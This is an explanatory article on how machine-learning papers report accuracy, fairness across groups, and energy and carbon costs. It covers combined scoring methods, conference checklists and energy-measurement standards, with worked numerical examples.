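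Authors also have to decide which groups to compare. Buolamwini and Gebru chose skin type because racial categories differ between countries and people of one race can have very different skin colours. NIST groups people in its tables by region of birth, and the National Physical Laboratory by self-defined ethnicity. These categories are not interchangeable. Skin type is easier to judge from a photograph, but Barocas and colleagues note that results by observable trait reveal little about race or gender as such, which are the basis of much discrimination. Authors can address this by stating which categories they used, who assigned them and why they fit the intended use.

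Combining characteristics reveals gaps that single ones hide, but it divides the sample into very small groups. NIST's false-positive tables use five regions, five age bands and two sexes, which makes 50 groups. Dividing the 401 British volunteers the same way would leave about eight people in each. More groups also mean more chance findings. If a system had no real differences between groups, 20 independent tests at the usual 5% level would still have a 64% chance of producing at least one false alarm.

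Barocas and colleagues separate confirmatory evaluations, which test a clear hypothesis about a few important groups with enough data on each, from exploratory ones, which look for problems worth following up. They consider most well-known disaggregated evaluations exploratory. A paper can report both kinds, provided it states which groups its authors chose before they saw the results. Leaving small groups out altogether would be worse, since poor results for a small group barely change the average.

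Even with good data, authors can choose what to show. *Fairness Hacking* (2023) describes two ways of making an unfair system look fair, by analogy with p-hacking, which means trying analyses until one gives a significant result. One is to add or drop characteristics. A report on Face++ that covered only men would have given error rates of 0.7% for darker skin and 0.8% for lighter skin. The other is to search for a metric that the system passes. The developer of the tool in the table of reoffenders could truthfully advertise equal PPV and equal opportunity, and leave out that innocent people in group A are four times as likely to be wrongly flagged.

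Papers also choose how to express a gap. In the British test, the false positive rate was about 5.5 percentage points higher for Black people than for white people, or about 140 times as high. Both figures are correct, but the ratio is unstable because the white rate is so close to zero. NIST publishes several summaries for each algorithm, including the ratios of the worst group's rate to the best group's and to the average.

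*Fairness Hacking* concludes that remedies for p-hacking also work against dropping characteristics, but that remedies for shopping among metrics are still at an early stage. Papers could deal with much of the problem by publishing the numbers of true positives, false positives, true negatives and false negatives for each group. Readers could then calculate every metric defined above except calibration, which needs the same counts at each score. Four numbers per group take up little space, and reporting formats such as model cards and the medical checklist TRIPOD+AI already have a place to report on fairness. Counts at several thresholds would also have made it easy to see that the British police software traded one kind of disparity for another.

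## How can accuracy, cost and fairness be compared together?

A paper that followed all the advice so far would report accuracy, energy or compute, and an error rate for each group. Readers would still have to choose between a more accurate model and one that is fairer or uses less energy or compute. Authors can leave that choice to readers by printing the figures side by side, or they can merge the figures into one score. A single score makes ranking easy, but authors must decide how much weight to give each quantity.

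### The Pareto frontier

If one model is at least as good as another on every measure and better on at least one, nobody who cares only about those measures has a reason to prefer the other, however much weight they give each one. The models that no other model beats in this way form the Pareto frontier.

In *Tug of Watts*, Sudhi, Billi and colleagues (2026) ran 13 open language models on medical questions and used CodeCarbon to estimate their electricity use. The table shows five of the models.

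| Model | Accuracy (%) | Energy (watt-hours) | On the frontier of these five? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 40.7 | 12 | Yes |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 60.9 | 22 | Yes |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 69.6 | 38 | Yes |
| Qwen3-4B | 68.6 | 40 | No, Llama-3.1-8B is better on both |
| Qwen3-14B | 74.7 | 77 | Yes |

The frontier depends on which models are compared. The team also fine-tuned each model, or trained it further on the task. The fine-tuned Qwen3-8B scored 76.9% using 64 watt-hours, so the original Qwen3-14B is no longer on the frontier. The energy figures don't include the fine-tuning itself.

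The frontier also excludes models that fall just short of it. Qwen3-4B misses it by one point of accuracy and two watt-hours, although each accuracy has a margin of error of about three points. Sudhi and colleagues object that a frontier offers no way to judge such near misses. They prefer a rating called CIRC, from *Smart but Costly?* (2025), which measures each model's distance from an ideal point and sorts the models into five bands. CIRC rates Qwen3-4B, Llama-3.2-3B and Llama-3.1-8B as "strong", and rates the most accurate model, a fine-tuned Qwen3-14B that scored 81.0% with 89 watt-hours, as "weak".

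A distance that combines accuracy and energy implies a rate at which one can be traded for the other, and the rate here is hard to defend for medicine. Choosing Llama-3.2-3B over the fine-tuned Qwen3-14B would double the number of wrong answers and save 67 watt-hours over the whole test, enough to run a 1,000-watt heater for four minutes.

### What leaderboards leave out

*Utility is in the Eye of the User* (Ethayarajh and Jurafsky, 2020) applies the economic concept of utility, the benefit a consumer gets from a product, to leaderboards. It treats a leaderboard as a consumer of models to compare the preferences implied by its ranking with those of the people who use the models.

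"Utility Is in the Eye of the User" (Ethayarajh and Jurafsky, 2020) describes three mismatches between leaderboard rankings and what users value. An improvement counts on a leaderboard only if the model moves up a place, whereas users gain from any improvement. Rankings also ignore the memory, electricity and waiting time that predictions require. Finally, they leave out robustness and fairness. Suppose a simple program scores 78% on a task, an older neural network 81% and the leading large model 92%. A small model that scores 85% would suit many users, but researchers have little incentive to build it because it wouldn't take first place.

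Ethayarajh and Jurafsky concede that researchers do build efficient models anyway, such as DistilBERT, a compressed version of BERT that is 40% smaller and 60% faster and keeps 97% of its language understanding. But they argue that leaderboards would encourage more of this work if they required authors to report size, energy use and speed. Users could then filter out models that are too large for them and decide how much weight to give each measure. A leaderboard's organizers could estimate these weights for a group of users by asking, for example, how much they would pay to cut the response time from 200 to 100 milliseconds.

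### Separate columns and adjustable weights

Liang, Bommasani and colleagues (2022), in *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models*, tested 30 models on 16 core tasks. Their benchmark, HELM, reports seven measures in separate columns: accuracy, calibration (whether a model's confidence matches how often it is right), robustness, fairness, bias, toxicity and efficiency. The results cover 98 of the 112 combinations of task and measure.

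Liang and colleagues left combining these results into a single score to future work, and doubted that any one formula could reflect everyone's values. When two models are compared, each is almost always better at something, so calling one better overall means judging which circumstances matter more. Liang and colleagues still consider single numbers useful, as GDP and calorie counts are, despite what they leave out.

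The separate columns showed patterns that a merged score would have hidden. On BBQ, the three most accurate models were the only ones whose answers to ambiguous questions leaned towards common social biases. Accuracy and fairness were strongly correlated, but fairness here meant accuracy after changes to the text, such as a switch of dialect, not the error-rate gaps in the previous section. Across all 30 models there was no strong trade-off between accuracy and efficiency, although within each family the larger models were more accurate and less efficient.

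HELM's columns have no weights, so readers can look at the ones that match their priorities, but they have many results to read. *Evaluating Agents using Social Choice Theory* (2023) describes a way to rank HELM's models by treating each measure as a voter. A user who wants an efficient model can count efficiency's vote six times, accuracy's four times and every other measure's once.

Ma, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2021), in *Dynaboard*, built a leaderboard with adjustable weights. It runs every model on the same hardware and merges five measures into a Dynascore:

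Dynascore = sum over all measures of weight × value ÷ exchange rate

The exchange rate is an estimate of how much of a measure model builders give up for one more point of accuracy. To calculate it, the software sorts the models by accuracy, divides the difference in the measure by the difference in accuracy for each neighbouring pair, and averages the absolute values. In a test of sentiment classification, DeBERTa was 2.33 points more accurate than RoBERTa but processed 1.45 fewer examples per second, a rate of 0.62. The average across all pairs is about 1.3, so 1.3 examples per second count as much as one point of accuracy. By default, accuracy has a weight of one half and each of the other four measures has a weight of one eighth.

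| Model | Accuracy (F1) | Examples per second | Memory (GB) | Fairness | Robustness | Dynascore |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 76.1 | 7.5 | 4.8 | 94.1 | 79.2 | 71.3 |
| RoBERTa | 73.7 | 9.0 | 4.1 | 93.9 | 77.8 | 70.1 |
| T5 | 73.2 | 7.1 | 9.1 | 93.4 | 78.0 | 69.3 |
| ALBERT | 70.6 | 10.2 | 2.0 | 93.3 | 78.4 | 68.7 |
| BERT | 68.7 | 8.8 | 6.0 | 93.5 | 72.8 | 66.8 |
| Same answer every time | 35.9 | 35.1 | 1.1 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 57.9 |
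| FastText | 53.3 | 32.5 | 1.7 | 78.5 | 65.8 | 57.4 |

The fairness column measures how often a model's answer stays the same when testers swap a pronoun or replace a name such as "James" with "Jamal". Robustness is a similar test with typing errors and rewording. A program that always gives the same answer therefore scores 100 on both, and it outranks FastText, which is 17 points more accurate. It is also on the Pareto frontier for these five measures, because no other program is as fast. Ma and colleagues gave accuracy half the weight because equal weights would favour useless programs like this one. *PhysicsBench* (2026), a leaderboard for engineering models, instead excludes such models before ranking the rest.

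When Ma and colleagues moved some of the weight to speed and memory, FastText rose from last place to third and T5 fell out of the top three, while DeBERTa stayed first. Users can see and change these weights, but the exchange rates that convert speed and memory into points of accuracy matter just as much and are less visible. The rate for memory in the table is about 2.4 gigabytes per point of accuracy, and nearly two thirds of it comes from one pair, RoBERTa and T5, whose accuracies differ by only half a point. Without that pair, memory would count more than twice as much. T5 is also worse than RoBERTa on both accuracy and memory, so the pair doesn't show a tradeoff between them. Ma and colleagues describe the rates as a starting point for users to adjust.

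### How other models affect the ranking

Santosh, Baride and Rizk (2026), in *AI-CARE*, present a tool that plots each model's performance against its carbon emissions and shows the Pareto frontier. For users who need a single ranking, it also calculates a score:

Score = α × scaled performance + (1 − α) × (1 − scaled carbon)

Scaling sets the lowest value among the compared models to 0 and the highest to 1. Raising α towards 1 makes the ranking depend on performance alone, and lowering it to 0 makes it depend on carbon alone. The default α is 0.5.

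Santosh and colleagues trained several kinds of image classifier on five datasets and found that including carbon in the score changed the rankings. This is unsurprising, since carbon determined half the score. Small models consistently scored well on the simplest datasets. On CIFAR-100, a harder one, deeper networks were only slightly more accurate than compact ones but emitted several times as much carbon. This result is more informative than the changed rankings, but every model trained for just ten passes through the data with identical settings, which may have been too few for the larger ones to reach their best accuracy.

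The scaling also means that adding a third model can change how two others rank, even if the third is not worth choosing. Suppose model A is 90% accurate and emits 20 kg, and model B is 80% accurate and emits 10 kg. With the default α, each scores exactly 0.5, as would any two models where one is more accurate and the other emits less. Adding a third model with 85% accuracy and 110 kg puts A ahead of B, by 0.95 to 0.5. If the third model has 40% accuracy and 15 kg instead, B leads by 0.9 to 0.5. Neither added model is worth choosing, because A beats the first on both measures and B beats the second on both.

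Gordienko, Jansen and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Arrow*, found a similar problem in HELM's results on MMLU, a test covering 57 subjects. They first compared models in pairs by majority vote, with accuracy, speed and answer length each counting as one vote. On formal logic, GPT-4 was more accurate than Qwen1.5 and gave shorter answers. Qwen1.5 was more accurate than GPT-3.5 and faster. But GPT-3.5 was faster than GPT-4 and gave shorter answers, so each model lost to another by two votes to one. Such cycles appeared in 51 subjects. Averaging the models' ranks avoids cycles, but then adding one model reversed the order of two others in 44 subjects.

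Gordienko and colleagues show that voting gives a consistent ranking if the models can be put in an order where each measure ranks one model highest and the others lower the further they are from it in either direction. This condition held for every subject in 1,426 of the 3,486 combinations of models and measures they checked.

The choice of formula also matters less when the measures rise and fall together. *ATLAS* (2026), a test of how models handle long texts, merges three scores for different abilities. When it switched between three kinds of average, no model moved more than three places in the ranking of 26. Accuracy and energy use are harder to merge because more accurate models often use more energy.

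### Ratios and learning curves

Another way to merge two figures is to divide one by the other. *The Environmental Cost of LLMs in AIED* proposes dividing training emissions by accuracy, but warns that this will probably reward undertrained models, because accuracy rises quickly early in training and then levels off. Suppose a model reaches 57% accuracy after emitting 1 kg, 78% after 2 kg and 88% after 4 kg. Its accuracy per kilogram, the inverse of the proposed ratio, falls from 57 points to 39 and then 22, so the model scores best if training stops early. Similarly, among the finished models in the medical test, Llama-3.2-1B had the most accuracy per watt-hour but answered 59% of the questions wrong.

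The paper's alternative assumes that accuracy A grows with emissions t as A = 1 − e^(−kt). The constant k then measures how efficiently a model learns:

k = −ln(1 − A) ÷ t

(The paper prints the formula without the first minus sign, which would make k negative.) This version assumes that accuracy approaches 100%. If the model in the example levels off at 90%, k comes out as 0.84 after 1 kg and 0.54 after 4 kg, so it still rewards stopping early. McGinness and colleagues therefore add a ceiling, A_max, and a delay, t₀:

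A = A_max × (1 − e^(−k(t − t₀)))

This equation has no direct solution for k, so their software records accuracy during training and finds the values of A_max and k that best fit the curve. For the model in the example, it would give an A_max of 90% and a k of about 1 per kilogram, whether training stopped after 2 kg or 4 kg. Each further 0.69 kg (ln 2 ÷ k) would halve the remaining gap between accuracy and A_max.

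McGinness and colleagues tested the method with six models on three small tasks, and on each task, training the models with higher k emitted less CO2. The definition of k roughly implies this result, so it is weak evidence that k is useful. A power law curve fitted most of the data better, but McGinness and colleagues recommend k because one number is easier to compare. They don't know whether the method works for large models.

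A model that quickly levels off at a low accuracy can also have a high k, so papers need to report A_max alongside k. Measuring t in kilowatt-hours instead of kilograms of CO2e would keep k from depending on the carbon intensity of the local grid.

### The smallest model that achieves the job

McGinness and colleagues also propose a rule that needs no weights, which they call the "Smallest Model that Achieves the Job" and offer as an alternative to the state of the art. The user first finds the most accurate model and then calculates a tolerance for each of the others:

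Tolerance = √(uncertainty of the best model² + uncertainty of the other model²)

A model is acceptable if its accuracy is below the best by no more than the tolerance, and the user picks the acceptable model with the lowest cost. The table shows the rule applied to three models, first with an uncertainty of 0.5 points for each and then with 3 points.

| Model | Accuracy | Cost | Points behind P | Acceptable if uncertainty is 0.5 (tolerance 0.71)? | Acceptable if uncertainty is 3 (tolerance 4.2)? |
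|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 90.0 | 100 | 0 | Yes | Yes |
| Q | 89.4 | 20 | 0.6 | Yes | Yes |
| R | 87.0 | 5 | 3.0 | No | Yes |

The user picks Q with the precise test and R with the imprecise one, although the models are the same. At an accuracy of about 90%, a standard error of 0.5 points takes roughly 3,600 test questions and one of 3 points takes about 100. An imprecise test therefore favours the smallest model, so authors who want to recommend a small model have a reason to use fewer test questions.

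McGinness and colleagues used this approach to choose a language model for their survey of NeurIPS papers. In a trial on 200 papers, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite did not differ significantly from the stronger Gemini 3.1 Pro. Its estimated odds of answering "yes" to a question about a paper were 15% higher, but the data are compatible with anything from about 9% lower to 46% higher. The better evidence for their choice is that the five strongest models, including these two, agreed on more than 90% of answers.

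The rule resembles the older one-standard-error method from statistics. *Model Evaluation, Model Selection, and Algorithm Selection in Machine Learning* (2018) describes this method as picking the simplest model within one standard error of the best. *Resonance Statistics-Informed Fitting Applied to Automated Cross Section Evaluation* (2026), a nuclear physics paper, found that the method chose models that were much too simple, and notes that it ignores the correlation between models tested on the same data.

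The tolerance formula has the same flaw. Suppose P and R answer the same 100 questions, and R misses every question that P misses plus three more. The uncertainty in their accuracy gap is then about 1.7 points instead of 4.2, so R is no longer acceptable. Authors can avoid both problems by comparing models question by question and deciding in advance how many points of accuracy they would give up for a lower cost.

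That decision is a value judgement, but the rule already contains one, because it treats any detectable gain in accuracy as worth any amount of resources. If the medical test's published margins are used as the uncertainties, the tolerance is 3.6 points, and the fine-tuned Qwen3-14B leads the next most accurate model by 4.1. The rule therefore selects it, although it used the most electricity of all the models and CIRC rated it "weak".

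The rule also does not measure fairness, because it uses average accuracy, which can hide poor results for a small group. Users could apply the rule to the worst-off group's accuracy instead, but accuracy estimates are usually more uncertain for small groups, so the tolerance would be widest for the groups with the least data.

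## What do the proposed checklists and standards ask authors to report?

Readers can compare models on accuracy, resource use and fairness only if authors publish the figures. Conferences collect some of these figures through checklists that authors fill in when they submit a paper. Some researchers have proposed forms for reporting energy and carbon, others have written guidelines that cover fairness, and industry groups have set rules for measuring electricity use. These documents differ in how much authors are asked to report and in what happens to those who don't answer.

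### Conference checklists

The NeurIPS 2026 paper template contains a checklist of 16 questions. Authors answer each with yes, no or N/A and justify the answer in one or two sentences. If the checklist is missing, the organizers reject the paper without reviewing it. Reviewers and the senior researchers who oversee them see the answers, and the conference publishes the final checklist with the paper.

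Authors must answer the questions, but a no is "perfectly acceptable" under the template if they justify it properly, for example by explaining that error bars would have taken too much computation. According to the template, a no will count against authors on only two questions: whether the paper's claims match its results, and whether it gives enough information to reproduce them. NeurIPS's handbook for 2026 includes similar advice for reviewers, along with an instruction to reward authors who are open about a paper's limitations.

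Question 8 asks whether the paper gives enough information about the compute needed to reproduce each experiment, meaning the type of processor, the memory and the running time. For one training run, "eight H100 GPUs for 72 hours" would be a complete answer. The guidelines under the question also tell authors to give the compute for each run, estimate the total, and disclose whether the whole project used more compute than the reported experiments, for example in failed runs.

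That last guideline asks authors to say whether the project used more compute, but not how much more. Development took 82% of the GPU-hours for the Allen Institute's Olmo 3 models, and a "yes" would have satisfied the guideline, as it would for a project that used an extra 2% on a crashed run.

The answer N/A is also ambiguous. The template's general instructions define it as either "not applicable" or "not available", but the guidelines for question 8, on compute, reserve it for papers without experiments. A reader who sees N/A there has to check the justification to learn whether the paper has no experiments or its authors kept no logs.

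The NeurIPS checklist has no question about energy, carbon or the number of parameters. When NeurIPS introduced it in 2021, the guidelines encouraged authors to use a carbon emissions tracker and publish the result, but the 2026 template doesn't mention trackers.

The checklist covers the environment only indirectly, through question 9, which asks whether the research conforms to the NeurIPS Code of Ethics "in every respect". Under the code, researchers should consider whether their work will harm the environment, for example by producing substantial amounts of greenhouse gases, and inspect models and datasets for suspected biases against people of a certain gender or race. Authors can do both and answer yes without publishing a number. NeurIPS can revoke a paper's publication for violating the code, but it would be hard to show that someone had failed to consider a possible harm.

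Fairness also appears under question 10, on broader impacts, which asks whether the paper discusses both positive and negative effects on society. Its examples include decisions that unfairly affect specific groups. Researchers doing foundational work can answer N/A if they explain why the work has no societal impact. The checklist doesn't ask for separate results by group, so a paper can meet it with a sentence acknowledging that a system might be less accurate for some people, without reporting error rates.

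The main natural language processing conferences, including ACL and EMNLP, share a reviewing system called ACL Rolling Review, whose Responsible NLP Research checklist has more demanding questions about compute. Question C1 asks for the number of parameters in the models used, the total computational budget (in GPU-hours, for example) and the computing infrastructure. The guidance asks for parameter counts even for familiar models such as BERT, so that readers don't have to look them up. According to the guidance, the budget must cover all experiments and "not just the final runs", but an estimate is better than nothing.

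For Olmo 3, this would mean reporting about 8.3 million GPU-hours instead of the 1.5 million that the final runs took. The weakness of C1 is that it combines three requests in one yes-or-no question. An author who gives the parameters and the GPU type but not the budget could reasonably answer yes or no.

The questions on tuning reflect the work of Card, Dodge and their colleagues, whose checklist in *Show Your Work* was a source for this one. Authors should describe how they searched for hyperparameters and report the results, including runs they stopped early. The guidance also suggests describing results with expected validation performance, the curve of best score against number of trials.

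For its 2021 conference, ACL's *Reproducibility Checklist* asked for the average running time of each model "or estimated energy cost", along with the number of parameters and the exact number of training runs. The current checklist no longer asks for energy and mentions the environment only as an example of a risk that authors might discuss, next to fairness and privacy. It asks authors who analyse bias to define the term and document which demographic groups their data represents. Like the NeurIPS checklist, it does not ask for a model's results by group.

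ACL Rolling Review lets authors answer "no" if they justify it, but rejects papers that systematically leave relevant questions without an answer or a justification. It can also reject papers whose authors fill in the checklist misleadingly. The answers became public with EMNLP 2025, when the organizers began to print them as an appendix to each accepted paper. In ACL Rolling Review's *EMNLP 2025 to include Responsible NLP Checklists as Paper Appendices* (2025), they hoped that authors would think more carefully about answers that everyone can see.

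Publishing completed checklists also reveals answers that add little. In one of the first public checklists, for a benchmark of the environmental impacts of small language models, Pham, Kieu and colleagues (2025, *Responsible NLP Checklist*) marked the question about potential risks as not applicable, although the form lists it as mandatory for all submissions.

Other large conferences ask for less. ICML based its 2024 guidelines on the 2022 NeurIPS checklist. Authors check their own papers against these guidelines, and reviewers consider them too. In 2024, ICML also required a statement of broader impact, but its template supplied a ready-made sentence for authors who had nothing to highlight. ICLR invites authors to add optional statements on ethics and reproducibility.

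The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) conference has a compulsory reproducibility checklist, with "yes", "partial", "no" and "N/A" as possible answers. The 2026 version asks for the processor models, the amount of memory and the range of hyperparameter values tried. These details let a reader work out whether the code would run on a particular machine. They are not enough to work out the total compute used for the research, which the checklist does not ask for.

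### Forms for energy and carbon

None of these conference checklists has an item for kilowatt-hours or CO2e. Researchers who want these figures reported have drafted their own forms, which are voluntary.

Henderson and colleagues tried to make reporting almost effortless. Their 2020 tracker generates a "carbon impact statement" that authors can paste into a paper, giving the kilograms of CO2e, the kilowatt-hours and an estimate in dollars of the damage from the emissions. *The State of AI Ethics Report (June 2020)* counts 13 compute and energy metrics underlying the statement. In 2019, Lottick and colleagues had proposed a similar automatically generated report that also shows what the same program would have emitted on other countries' electricity grids.

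A pasted sentence is convenient but omits the steps of the calculation. The one for Henderson's own experiments gives 24.3 kWh and 8.0 kg of CO2eq, from which a reader can work out a rate of about 330 grams per kWh. The sentence alone doesn't show whether the energy figure includes cooling or which grid supplied the power, so a reader can't adjust the estimate.

#### The climate performance model card

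Hershcovich, Bingler and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Climate Awareness in NLP Research*, proposed a form that researchers can complete without a tracker. Their climate performance model card has eleven items. The first five make up a minimum version:

| Item | Minimum card |
|---|---|
| 1 | Whether the finished model is public |
| 2 | Time taken to train the final model |
| 3 | Time taken by all experiments, including tuning |
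| 4 | Power of the GPU and CPU, in watts |
| 5 | Where the computers were |

The extended version adds the carbon intensity of the local grid, the emissions of the final model, the emissions of all experiments and the average emissions of processing one example. Its last two items cover any environmental benefit of the work and general comments. Item 1 is included because others can use a published model instead of training their own.

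The minimum card doesn't include emissions, but a reader can estimate them by multiplying the hours, the power and the local grid's carbon intensity.

For power, the card uses the chips' thermal design power (TDP), which approximates their maximum draw. If the team's eight GPUs are rated at 700 watts each and run for 72 hours, the card's method gives 403 kWh, or 179 kg of CO2e at the world average of 445 grams per kWh. The more careful calculation, with an average draw of 400 watts per GPU and a PUE of 1.2, gave 123 kg. The card overestimates power but leaves out PUE, so the two errors partly cancel.

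A larger error is possible because item 4 doesn't mention the number of chips. The instructions tell authors to add up the ratings of all the components, but someone who entered the 700 watts of a single GPU would report an eighth of the right figure. A separate line for the number of chips would prevent this.

Hershcovich and colleagues give transparency more weight than accuracy. They ask authors who doubt a figure to publish it with their level of confidence instead of leaving it out. They borrowed this approach from the Greenhouse Gas Protocol, the framework companies use to report emissions, which also requires companies to disclose and justify anything they exclude.

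They also warn against using the card to judge the quality of research. The value of a paper often becomes clear only months or years later, and researchers with older, less efficient hardware would be at a disadvantage. They do want evaluations of models to count climate performance as well as accuracy. It is reasonable to judge a model separately from the paper that introduces it, but reviewers would find this hard, since they often judge a paper by how well its model performs.

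Hershcovich and colleagues expect that if climate reporting became compulsory and brought rewards, some authors would use it for greenwashing unless somebody checked the figures. None of the conference checklists includes such a check. Reviewers can see whether a paper reports its GPU-hours, but they have no access to the logs behind the figure.

#### Questions for recommender-system papers

Wegmeth, Vente and colleagues (2025), in *Green Recommender Systems*, drew up 19 questions for papers on recommender systems, which suggest products, films or songs to users. They first used a smart power plug to measure the energy use of typical experiments. The questions cover the hardware, its location, the mix of energy sources, how long the main tasks took, the project's total energy use in kilowatt-hours and its carbon footprint. The footprint should include travel and hardware manufacturing where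 relevant, and the energy figures should separate data processing, training and prediction.

Question 10 asks whether the authors ran experiments that they didn't report. Wegmeth et al. included it because readers can't reliably estimate a project's total energy use from the energy of its published experiments alone. They asked colleagues to estimate that total, including tuning, crashes, bugs and repeated runs, as a multiple of the energy of one flawless run. The answers ranged from 5 to 300, with a median of 40.

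Other questions have to be answered with argument instead of measurement, such as how the work contributes to sustainable research practices and whether it aligns with sustainability goals. These are easy to answer with general statements, and they lengthen the list without giving readers anything to compare. The questions on energy, duration and unreported runs are more useful. Wegmeth and colleagues recommend including the answers in the paper's text instead of attaching a form. That suits readers of a single paper but makes it harder to collect figures from many papers.

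Their list also asks whether authors offset their emissions, whereas Hershcovich and colleagues tell authors not to report voluntary climate payments as offsets. Wegmeth and colleagues describe offsets as a supplement to reducing emissions, and their own example shows why papers should report offsets and emissions separately. Their experiments emitted 446.5 kg of CO2e, and they planted 42 trees, each of which they expected to absorb 10 kg a year. The trees would therefore need more than a year to absorb those emissions. A paper that subtracted the trees from its footprint would report zero emissions for an experiment that used about 6,600 kWh.

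#### Five metrics for every paper

In the position paper presented at ICML 2026, Chiu asks authors to report five figures. With the values from the example run at the world average, they would look like this:

| Metric | Example |
|---|---|
| Total energy | 276 kWh |
| Carbon emissions | 123 kg CO2e |
| Carbon intensity of the grid | 445 g CO2e per kWh |
| PUE | 1.2 |
| Region | Country or cloud zone |

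Readers can check the reported figures against each other, because energy multiplied by carbon intensity should equal emissions. They can also use the reported region to check the carbon intensity against public data.

Chiu defines emissions as energy times carbon intensity, which works only if the energy figure already includes the data centre's overhead. An author who entered the 230 kWh that the computers used would report 103 kg, and a reader who then applied the PUE would get 123 kg. A standard form would need to specify whether the energy figure should include overhead.

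Chiu argues for the metrics on scientific as much as environmental grounds. In Chiu's view, a claim that a method is efficient is incomplete without energy data. Carbon figures alone can't replace that data because emissions also depend on where the computation runs. Chiu estimates that the same 1,000 GPU-hours emit 6 kg of carbon in Quebec and 195 kg in Australia.

To avoid penalizing researchers whose electricity comes from coal, Chiu recommends reporting both energy and carbon, accepting approximate estimates, and adding a figure normalized to a reference grid. The normalized figure is energy multiplied by the same constant for every paper, so its units may mean more to readers, but it ranks papers exactly as kilowatt-hours do.

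Chiu proposes that conferences adopt the metrics in three stages. They would first add optional fields to their submission forms, then publish statistics on the answers, and finally expect full reporting for large training runs. Meanwhile, reviewers would question efficiency claims made without energy data.

McGinness and colleagues would immediately require every submission to state the total mass of carbon dioxide that its methods and experiments emitted, and they put their own figure, 2.49 kg, directly under the abstract. They recommend reporting k, their measure of how efficiently a model learns, but would not require it. A single carbon figure is easy for a conference to demand and for a reader to find. Without the kilowatt-hours, however, a reader can't tell whether a low figure reflects an experiment that used little energy or a clean electricity grid. Chiu's additional figures solve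 this problem.

#### Fields for published models

Besides papers, developers can report these figures on hubs, the websites where they usually publish models for others to download. On Hugging Face, the largest hub, the metadata (structured information) attached to each model has a field for emissions in grams of CO2e, with further entries for the source of the estimate, the type of training, the location and the hardware. *Exploring the Carbon Footprint of Hugging Face's ML Models* (2023) proposed that developers report emissions for every model in the same unit, along with the factors that affect them.

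Vector Institute's *Sustainable Open-Source AI Requires Tracking the Cumulative Footprint of Derivatives* presents a wider scheme called Data and Impact Accounting. Developers often adapt one open model into many others, each with its own training run, so the family's footprint can be much larger than the original's. The scheme would record a model's training emissions, the models it was adapted from, and its water use, which few other proposals cover. Under the full proposal (2026), major open releases would include these reports by 2027, and conferences would add environmental questions to their checklists, with higher expectations for papers that use a lot of computing power.

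### Documents that cover fairness

The best-known format for reporting results by group is the model card, which Margaret Mitchell, Timnit Gebru and colleagues introduced in 2019. It is a short document published with a model. Its nine sections cover the model's details, intended uses, relevant factors, metrics, evaluation data, training data, quantitative analyses, ethical considerations, and caveats and recommendations.

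Three of these sections matter most for fairness. Under "factors", developers list the groups and conditions across which performance might vary, such as skin type or lighting. Under "metrics", they explain their choice of measures and any decision threshold. Under "quantitative analyses", they report results for each factor separately and for groups defined by several factors, such as darker-skinned women, for whom *Gender Shades* found the highest error rates.

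Developers choose which groups and metrics to report on the card. They need this flexibility because a speech recognizer and a credit-scoring model affect different people in different ways, but it also allows the selective reporting that *Fairness Hacking* describes. A developer can fill in every section and still omit a comparison that the model would fail. Asking developers to explain their choices makes such omissions harder to hide, but doesn't prevent them.

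The original model card, proposed by Mitchell and colleagues, didn't include compute, energy or carbon. Hugging Face later added an environmental impact section to its model card template, with lines for hardware type, hours used, cloud provider, region and emissions. ACL Rolling Review recommends that template, while NeurIPS's handbook recommends the original model card.

Gebru and colleagues also designed datasheets for datasets, a list of questions for a dataset's creators about why and how they made it, what it contains and how others should use it. One question is whether the dataset identifies groups, for example by age or gender, and how they are distributed. The answer helps a reader judge whether the data could support a disaggregated evaluation, but the datasheet doesn't cover the performance of models trained on the data.

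In medicine, TRIPOD+AI sets out what papers should report about models that predict a patient's diagnosis or future health. An international group published the guideline, which has 27 main items, in 2024 as an update of an older one. It asks authors to describe known health inequalities between sociodemographic groups, explain any methods they used to make the model fair, and report performance for key subgroups with confidence intervals.

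NeurIPS and ACL Rolling Review ask whether authors have discussed fairness, whereas TRIPOD+AI asks for the results that such a discussion would need. This is partly because a clinical model has identifiable patients, while many machine learning papers describe general methods. But a paper on a medical model still faces weaker expectations about fairness at NeurIPS than at a journal that enforces TRIPOD+AI. TRIPOD+AI doesn't ask authors to report energy use or carbon emissions.

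REFORMS, published in 2024 by Sayash Kapoor and colleagues, is a checklist for scientists who use machine learning to study other subjects, such as civil wars or disease. Its 32 questions focus on errors that invalidate findings, especially leakage, in which information about the answers gets into the training data. It asks authors to describe their computing environment so that others can repeat the analysis. It doesn't ask for model size, energy, carbon or a fairness metric, so it overlaps with the documents on efficiency on only one point.

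### Standards for measuring energy

Checklists that ask for energy use in kilowatt-hours produce comparable figures only if authors measure it the same way. In 2023, Luccioni and Hernandez-Garcia called for a standardized approach, such as an International Organization for Standardization (ISO) standard, because carbon figures varied so much depending on what authors included. Industry groups have since produced several standards, mostly for deployed systems rather than research projects.

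MLPerf, run by the industry consortium MLCommons, is a set of benchmarks for how fast computers train and run models. MLPerf Power adds optional rules for measuring the electricity they use. For the inference benchmarks, submitters connect an approved power analyser between the system and its electricity supply, so the reading covers the fans, memory and other components that software trackers miss. This addresses the underestimates found in the tests of CodeCarbon. But submitters run prescribed models on systems they have prepared for the purpose, so the results are most useful for choosing hardware and don't show how much electricity a research project used.

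The AI Energy Score, launched in 2025 by Hugging Face, Salesforce and other partners, measures the GPU energy that each model uses to process 1,000 examples of a task on an Nvidia H100. It then gives each model one to five stars relative to others on the same task. Using the same chip for every model removes much of the variation that makes published energy figures hard to compare. But a model can lose a star when developers release more efficient competitors, even if its own energy use hasn't changed, so the measured energy is the better figure to cite in a paper.

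The Software Carbon Intensity specification, or SCI, comes from the Green Software Foundation, an industry group. It defines a rate of emissions for any piece of software:

SCI = (E × I + M) ÷ R

E is the energy used, I the carbon intensity of the grid, M a share of the emissions from making the hardware, and R the unit of work, such as one request. Suppose the example server draws 3.84 kW, including the data centre's overhead, at 445 grams per kWh. In an hour it emits 1,709 grams, and its share of the manufacturing emissions adds about 43 grams. If it answers 10,000 requests in that hour, the SCI is 0.18 grams per request. At 20,000 requests and the same power, the SCI would be half that, so a reader has to know how busy the server was.

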